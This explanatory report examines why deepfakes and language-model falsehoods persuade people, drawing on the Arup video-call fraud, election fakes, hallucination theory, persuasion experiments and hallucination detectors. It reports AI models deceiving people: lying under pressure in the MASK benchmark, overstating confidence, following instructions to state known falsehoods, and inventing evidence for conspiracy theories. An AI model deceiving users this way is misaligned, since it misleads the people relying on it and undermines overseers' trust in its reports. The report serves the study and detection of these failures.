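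The call was probably more persuasive because he knew little about fakes. Hong Kong police said they had never seen a fake video conference used in this kind of fraud, so he had little reason to expect one. The same call should persuade fewer people now.

The request was also more plausible than it might sound. Finance departments handle confidential payments, and the employee seems to have doubted the email rather than the idea of a secret transaction. The call then seemed to provide the confirmation a careful employee would look for, from several people at once. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, points out that after the meeting the fraudsters moved on to familiar routines of instructions, approvals and transfers.

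The Arup case is good evidence that people don't always reject a message once it makes them suspicious. It is weaker evidence of how realistic the fake had to be. Chan believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and added artificial voices, which suggests that the fake colleagues may not have interacted much. Nobody knows whether a voice call from the supposed chief financial officer would have been enough.

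The week between the first transfer and the last also contributed to the loss. If the 15 transfers were equal, stopping after the first would have saved more than HK$186 million. The employee discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters.

### What the losses can't show

How much a fraud costs depends heavily on whom it reaches. Czybik and colleagues cite a report by the security company Barracuda Networks, which attributes 66% of data breaches to personalised attacks, though these make up 0.1% of phishing emails. Even if every other breach came from ordinary phishing, a personalised email would be about 1,900 times as likely as an ordinary one to lead to a breach. In the experiments, personalisation raised click rates two- to sixfold. Most of the remaining gap must have other causes, such as attackers choosing valuable targets and working harder after the click.

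Loss totals for voice-clone or impersonation fraud have the same limitation, because they combine the effects of the number of attempts, the victims' wealth, the persuasiveness of the story and the quality of the imitation. A victim may never learn whether the caller used a cloned voice or was a good mimic, and can't know whether a worse imitation would have worked. Losses could rise because the fakes have improved, or because fraudsters are making more calls or asking for larger sums. To isolate the effect of realism, investigators would also need to know about failed attempts, and to compare good and bad imitations used to tell similar victims the same story.

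### Election fakes and open exaggeration

An election fake has to influence many people to change a result, whereas the Arup fraudsters had to persuade only one. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined the cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them. It estimated that something similar to each of the deceptive ones could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

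Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem, and that demand for it matters more than supply. Their cost estimates support the view that these fakes didn't need AI. Realism may still have mattered, as it may have with cheapfakes. The review also covers 2024, when the tools were worse and more expensive than they are now.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The Taiwanese interviewees saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain narratives seem more common online than they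 were.

Creators have a reason to tell researchers that they don't deceive people, so the Indian interviews may understate hidden use. But even an openly artificial video can have a political effect. A caricature of an opponent as a thief doesn't have to be realistic, and it may reinforce a suspicion that viewers already have. The Taiwanese account also fits the evidence on repetition, since many unremarkable posts can make a claim familiar even if none of them is a convincing fake.

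Deceptive images are also used to discredit politicians. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions synthetic group portraits that linked the New York politician Zohran Mamdani and other public figures to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Such an image needs to look like a photograph because it is meant as evidence of a meeting. It also relies on the meeting seeming plausible, and the public already knows that Epstein mixed with powerful people. Fact-checks establish that these images were false and circulated, but not how many voters believed them or changed their vote.

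### The explosion that didn't happen

In May 2023 a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. Accounts with blue ticks, which had once indicated a verified identity but were by then for sale, helped spread it. One of them posed as a Bloomberg news feed. US share prices dipped briefly, then recovered after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

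The picture had visible flaws. The building did not match the Pentagon, and parts of a fence ran into each other. But an attack on the Pentagon was conceivable, the image looked real enough at a glance, and the account names made it seem like news. Wu and colleagues describe it as circulating as breaking crisis coverage, where people expect surprising claims and blurry pictures.

Investors didn't have to believe the claim for it to affect prices. Suppose a real attack would cut share prices by 5%, and traders think there is a 6% chance the report is true. The expected fall is 0.3%, so it makes sense for them to sell at once at a slightly lower price instead of waiting for confirmation. A fake can therefore do damage even when people would say in a survey that they don't believe it, as long as they have to act quickly.

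The damage was also limited because officials denied the story while it was still new. The claim was easy to check, since many people can see whether there has been an explosion at a famous building. A false claim about a private conversation would have been harder to disprove, even with a worse picture.

### Which cases become known

These cases are not a random sample of fakes. Ferrara chose the cases in his survey to illustrate different mechanisms, and warns that victims handle many incidents privately or never report them. Wu and colleagues also caution that public reports can't be used to measure how common misuse is.

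Missing cases can distort the comparison between plausibility and realism as well as the total number of cases. Suppose fraudsters try 100 crude fakes and 100 polished ones, and 10 of the crude ones and 30 of the polished ones succeed. If investigators uncover 90% of the crude successes but only 20% of the polished ones, the public record will contain nine crude successes and six polished ones. Anyone who relied on that record would conclude that crude fakes work better, although polished ones succeeded three times as often.

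Other kinds of selection bias the evidence towards realism. Journalists are more likely to report a fraud if it involves new technology, so a deepfaked video call became international news while many forged invoices did not. Employees who hung up on a fake colleague seldom appear in the news. The phishing tests avoid much of this problem because the organisers know about every email they send, including those nobody clicks on. But they cover only one kind of fake, and the company that Rozema and Davis studied excluded very distressing stories, such as family emergencies, which real fraudsters can use.

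### Testing the file and testing the claim

Defences against fakes test different things. Some software looks for traces of generation or editing in a file. Provenance systems attach a record of where a file came from. The C2PA standard, for example, adds cryptographically signed statements about how the file was created and edited. A watermark hides a signal of the file's origin in the image itself, where compatible software can read it.

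Wu and colleagues stress that a valid provenance record can show how someone produced a file without showing that the event in it happened. For example, a genuine photograph of an old fire can have a valid record and a false caption. A missing record also proves little, since taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it. Provenance records may be more useful for defending a real recording, such as one that a politician falsely calls a deepfake.

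| Defence | What it tests | Against the Arup call | Against an old photograph with a false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Signs of generation or editing | Might have raised an alarm | No help |
| Provenance record | Origin and editing of the file | Little help without a record to check | May reveal the date, but not the false caption |
| Calling back on a known number | Whether the person made the request | Would probably have stopped the payment | No help unless a known person supplied it |
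| Independent confirmation | Whether the claim is true | Would probably have stopped the payment | Can expose the false claim |

Detectors can also produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that one video call in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. In 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Ferrara adds that detection becomes less reliable when a file is compressed or re-encoded, as often happens when people share it.

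Checking the claim works however good the fake is, but only if the check is independent. The Arup employee got what looked like confirmation on a call that the fraudsters controlled. Several matching pictures can mislead people in the same way. According to Wu and colleagues, some image generators can keep the same people consistent across a series of images, so agreement between pictures is weak evidence that any of them is genuine. Others can search the web for accurate details and put a real street sign into a picture of an event that never happened.

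A useful check therefore goes through a channel the sender did not choose, such as a phone number from the company's own directory or the bank's record of a payment instead of a screenshot of it. Fraudsters try to prevent this by demanding secrecy or haste, so a company can't leave the decision to check to whoever receives the request. If it requires a second person to confirm every large transfer, the check doesn't depend on the employee becoming suspicious.

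Organisations can also reduce the damage without expecting everyone to recognise a fake. Rozema and Davis studied 17 simulated emails that some employees clicked on and others reported. For 53% of these emails, the first report came before the first click. Half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. A security team that acted on the first report could have removed many of these emails from other inboxes, including those of employees who would have found them plausible.

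## Why are the false statements of language models so plausible, and who believes them?

The fraudsters and campaigners in these cases knew what they wanted people to believe, but a language model can produce a convincing falsehood without anyone planning it. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes an answer by adding likely words one at a time. The answer is usually true if the training text settles the question, but the model can still write a plausible one if it doesn't, because it has learned what answers to such questions look like.

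In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The invented title has the right field and style, and the year GPT-4o gave was off by only one. A reader who knew Kalai's work in general would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

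Language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns that occur millions of times in their training text. They can't work out a birthday from such patterns, since nothing else about a person predicts the date. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Models' errors therefore tend to be ones that general knowledge can't rule out, which makes them hard for readers to rule out too. Richter and colleagues found that people are most vulnerable to false statements on subjects like these, where they have no firm beliefs.

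Some errors are not plausible at all. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. Models process text in chunks of several letters, so they have difficulty counting individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. Mistakes like this deceive few people because anyone can check them at a glance.

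### Generating a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and leave nonsense out of their main analysis. Their mathematics therefore explains why models make errors, but not why those errors are plausible. They are plausible because models are trained on likely text.

They compare writing a statement with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. In this imaginary test, half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting each statement to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. If V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors, the threshold is 1/E, and the result is:

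rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors when judging) − V/E − δ

If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. Probabilities add up to one, so the missing probability must have gone to other statements, most of which are false when errors far outnumber valid statements. The 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

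The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model's statements pass the judge and how often real training text does. Pretraining, the first stage of training, usually makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities of the statements that pass up or down.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E, the ratio of valid responses to errors, is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and δ is 1%, at least 18% of the model's answers are errors. If nothing in the training text helps distinguish the right date from the others, the judge is wrong nearly half the time and almost every answer is an error.

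Developers can't easily count the facts missing from a model's training text, but they can estimate them with a method Alan Turing devised. The share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for will probably be missing from that text, and Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

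The full theorem also subtracts a margin for chance, which shrinks slowly as the training text grows. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20% share, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples, and about 18% with 100 million.

The theory defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and models can repeat them.

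The theorem also does not show that hallucination is unavoidable. A program would never hallucinate if it used only a list of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but developers train models further after pretraining, which can teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second explanation for why models still guess.

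### Exams that reward guessing

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep making things up because of the tests developers use to compare them. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. On a right-or-wrong test, a guess can only help, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

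Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces this to p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty for a mistake is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. The table shows the expected score for answering.

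| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two schemes and decline to answer under the third. Stating the threshold in the question matters because the right level of caution depends on the use. Someone looking for a film title may want a guess that is 40% likely to be right, while a doctor checking a dose may not want one that is 95% likely to be right.

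The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues didn't compare models trained under different marking schemes. Their account also depends on developers caring a lot about leaderboards, which is likely but hard to measure. Search tools don't remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores higher by guessing.

### Error rates in late 2026

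Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, does penalise mistakes. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then lowered most scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

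The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. The rate is easy to misread. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or roughly 70%, even though it was right about three times as often as it was wrong.

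Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply, by similar arithmetic, that about 59% of its responses were correct and 5% were wrong. The table shows the same answers scored with different penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | about 17 | about −130 |

Which model looks better depends on the marking scheme, much as Kalai and colleagues would expect. The bottom row exaggerates the difference, since a model told about the penalty of 9 might decline to answer more often. Anthropic describes the same trade-off between two of its models. Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A test that counted only correct answers would show an improvement, but Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower.

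OpenAI's own figure is harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, Astra's 4.2% can't be compared with Argon's 4%.

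None of these figures measures how many people believe the errors. Users may be more likely to believe a model's errors when it makes fewer of them, because they have good reason to trust it. If a model is right 95% of the time and users can't tell which answers are wrong, it is sensible for them to trust every answer, but they will then believe every error.

### Readers can't see the model's doubts

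The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers often indicate which of its answers are doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether this information reaches readers. They showed 301 people in the US answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models had answered either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or short trivia questions.

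Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models assigned the correct answer the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the ordinary explanations rated it higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. People used to a higher success rate would seem overconfident in this test, but that doesn't explain why they were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

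In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. Readers trusted answers less when the text began with "I am not sure", as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length was unrelated to accuracy. A long explanation did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones any better than a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was.

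Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. Participants judged the model's answers more accurately in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

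These models are old, but the mismatch between wording and confidence persists. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its much newer Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Mistakes, orders and deception

The Opus 5 cases fall between hallucination and deceptive output. The model did not represent the answer as false, so it wasn't lying about the fact, but its wording misrepresented how sure it was. Anthropic also reports clearer cases of deceptive output. Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges that they will do little harm.

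In most experiments on AI persuasion, the researchers told a model which side to argue. Any falsehoods in its argument may be hallucinations, deceptive outputs or a mixture of both, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. The results show how persuasive a model can be when someone wants it to mislead. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, in which nobody has told the model which side to argue.

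### False verdicts with reasons attached

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested what an explanation adds to a false statement. They had GPT-3 explain news headlines and trivia by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One headline falsely claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the claim by describing a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign.

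The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

| Change in belief | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

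A bare verdict contains no argument, so its effect shows how far people relied on the AI as a source. Adding an explanation increased that effect by a little under half. People who trusted the AI more were more influenced by bare verdicts, but trust did not make the explanations more effective. For false headlines, explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were 0.35 points less convincing, so participants paid at least some attention to the reasoning.

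Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The difference may have little to do with deception. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation that agrees can raise their rating only a little, while a deceptive one that disagrees can lower it a lot. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

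The materials also had at least one flaw. In one trivia example, the researchers treat the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the statement that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This error doesn't affect the main results, which are for headlines, but it shows how easily careful people can miss a plausible falsehood.

### How much of persuasion is falsehood?

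In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

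Models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Personalisation seemed to add far more in the phishing tests, where a message had to look relevant before anyone would click.

Conversations with more factual claims also contained more false ones. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate.

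False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Nor were models more persuasive when they made more false claims, after controlling for the total number of claims. But the instruction changed accuracy only slightly, so this was a weak test of how a large number of fabricated claims would affect persuasion.

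A follow-up study also suggests that the quantity of information matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, including world champion debaters. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Even after the debaters were coached, the models moved opinions by 4.1 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of a human reply. They changed length and speed together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

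These experiments measured political opinions, which are not true or false in the way that a statement about someone's birthday is. They show that people respond to a large supply of apparent facts and that some of those facts are wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones people came to believe.

Training for persuasion may still make models less accurate, though the effect depends on the method. Researchers found in 2024 that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating it. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one most likely to change the user's mind. For open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training on examples of successful conversations, by contrast, made claims more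 accurate but not more persuasive.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests false belief more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

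| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. Participants rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. But large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

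Belief in the first experiment started at about 55, so a rise of 13.6 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 if ratings are treated as probabilities, close to the factor of 2 assigned to a crude fake in the earlier examples. People who are unsure are the easiest to persuade, and these participants had chosen theories they found neither obviously true nor absurd, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could convince people of something they consider ridiculous.

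Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the share of plainly false claims in its arguments for a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model must therefore have been able to recognise many of the falsehoods, which suggests that some of its earlier claims were deceptive rather than mistaken. In about 15% of conversations it no longer argued for the theory, and belief in the theory fell.

Even when the model followed both instructions, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and it kept about 64% of the standard model's effect. A reader who checked each claim would find little wrong. The reader's mistake is to treat a dozen supporting facts as strong evidence. By Bayes' rule they are weak evidence, because a model told to argue for the theory could find a dozen whether or not the theory was true.

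The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the three that complied, Claude raised belief the most, though 41% of its claims were false, compared with over 80% for the others. The models differed in other ways, but this is another sign that persuasion doesn't depend on the number of lies.

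### Is it the claim, the wording or the source?

None of these experiments varied a claim's initial plausibility while keeping the model's answer the same. Costello and colleagues came closest to holding plausibility constant, by choosing theories people were unsure about. Comparing true and false headlines in Danry's experiment doesn't isolate plausibility either, because accepting a wrong verdict means believing a false headline but disbelieving a true one.

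The evidence on fluency is indirect, but most of it suggests that ease of reading doesn't make false statements more convincing. Danry and colleagues found no difference in length or reading level between honest and deceptive explanations, so ease of reading can't explain why the deceptive ones were more persuasive. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations raised readers' confidence, even though they take more effort to read than a single sentence. People may take the length as a sign of knowledge. Smooth writing could still matter by removing mistakes that would make readers suspicious, but every model in these experiments wrote well, so the results can't show whether bad writing would have been less convincing.

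The bare verdicts are the best evidence that the AI's standing as a source matters on its own. But Danry and colleagues did not attribute the same verdicts to a person or a newspaper, so their experiment can't show whether people trusted the AI in particular or would have believed any apparent fact-checker.

### Who is easier to persuade?

Attitudes to AI predicted how far a model could sway people better than politics did. When Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the model argued. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

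People who feel knowledgeable about a topic may be no better protected against false statements about it. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. People who did well on puzzles that reward careful thought were no less affected by the AI's wrong verdicts than others. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and in the debating experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

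### Using a model to correct a false belief

The same ability can reduce false beliefs. In the GPT-4o experiments, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11 to 13 points when the model argued against it, and instructing the model to stay accurate did not significantly weaken this effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to theories about events still unfolding, when a model has less established evidence to draw on.

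Models can also undo the damage they do. After the first conspiracy experiment, participants who had heard the model argue for a theory learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below its level before the first conversation. Fact-checks in the deepfake experiments, by contrast, did not restore the politicians' reputations. The conspiracy participants, however, received an immediate correction of the specific claims they had just heard, which someone misled by a chatbot at home will usually not get.

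Arguing against a theory also had much more effect than arguing for it on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Even the models that raised belief increased the sharing of supportive posts by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may accept a doubtful claim privately but hesitate to share it publicly. The posts were hypothetical, but if real behaviour is similar, users will pass on a model's falsehoods less readily than its corrections.

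## How can a plausible falsehood from a language model be detected?

A reviewer who judges a model's answers by how plausible they sound will catch false answers that few people would have believed and miss the ones more likely to mislead. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, 80 implausible and 20 plausible, and the reviewer catches all of the implausible ones and none of the plausible ones. The reviewer has caught 80% of the falsehoods. But if a reader would have believed 2% of the implausible answers and 60% of the plausible ones, the reviewer has prevented only 1.6 of 13.6 false beliefs, or 12%.

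Software can fail in the same way. Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If a detector always ranks the 80 implausible falsehoods above true answers, but can't tell the 20 plausible ones from true answers at all, its AUROC is:

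0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Most researchers would consider that a very good score. Whether a detector helps with plausible falsehoods depends on what signal it measures.

| Method | Signal | Plausible falsehoods that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sources | Whether a document supports the claim | Errors in the document, and claims that go slightly beyond it |
| Repeating the question | Whether the answers agree | Errors the model makes every time |
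| Comparing answers with the model's beliefs | Whether the model answers differently under pressure | Honest mistakes |
| Classifying internal activations | Patterns in the model's calculations | Errors that the model produces in the same way as facts |

### Checking the claim against a source

Checking a claim against a document is the most direct method, because it tests the claim rather than the model. A library catalogue would have shown that GPT-4o invented the title it gave for Kalai's dissertation, however well the title suited its supposed author. But someone has to find the right document and decide whether it supports the claim, and companies increasingly leave that decision to another language model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research by Qian and others in which these models accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify. The hardest unsupported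 claims to catch are probably those that stay on the passage's subject but say slightly more than it does.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes software that judges whether the supplied documents support a language model's answer by reading the internal calculations of a second model as it processes that answer. The software therefore also works on answers from models whose internals are secret. But its training and test examples were labelled by the same rules, so a good score can't show whether the software detects real support or just follows the labellers' conventions. Even a perfect version would pass an answer that repeated a mistake in the documents.

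### Asking the same question again

If no document is available, a user can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Most readers would find either one plausible, but the disagreement shows that the model is unreliable on this question.

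Their method collects ten answers and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, a simple version of the formula is:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

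Semantic entropy doesn't depend on how plausible an answer seems, so it can catch many falsehoods that a reader would miss, including DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong birthdays for Kalai. But it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They give common misconceptions in the training text as one cause of such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets. The classifiers in the lower rows use a model's internal activations, as explained later in this section.

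| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was no better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, and often worse, because the model repeated these errors more consistently than some correct answers. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

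A second model helped detect self-consistent errors because different models tend to make different ones. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. A misconception common in both models' training text would still go undetected, and readers may well share it. Tan and colleagues suspect that such misconceptions cause some of the errors but did not test this.

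Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole approach, finding that detection techniques measure consistency rather than correctness.

### Comparing an answer with the model's own beliefs

A deceptive output contradicts what the model represents as true, so researchers can look for that contradiction without relying on how the answer sounds. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) defined a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to say something else. For each of 1,500 examples, they put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press release for a client with something to hide. They then asked about the same fact three times in a neutral way. They counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted a consistent neutral answer.

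They tested 30 models. Among ten well-known ones, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models are now old. Researchers should measure honesty separately from accuracy, because models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (−0.60 between computing power and honesty).

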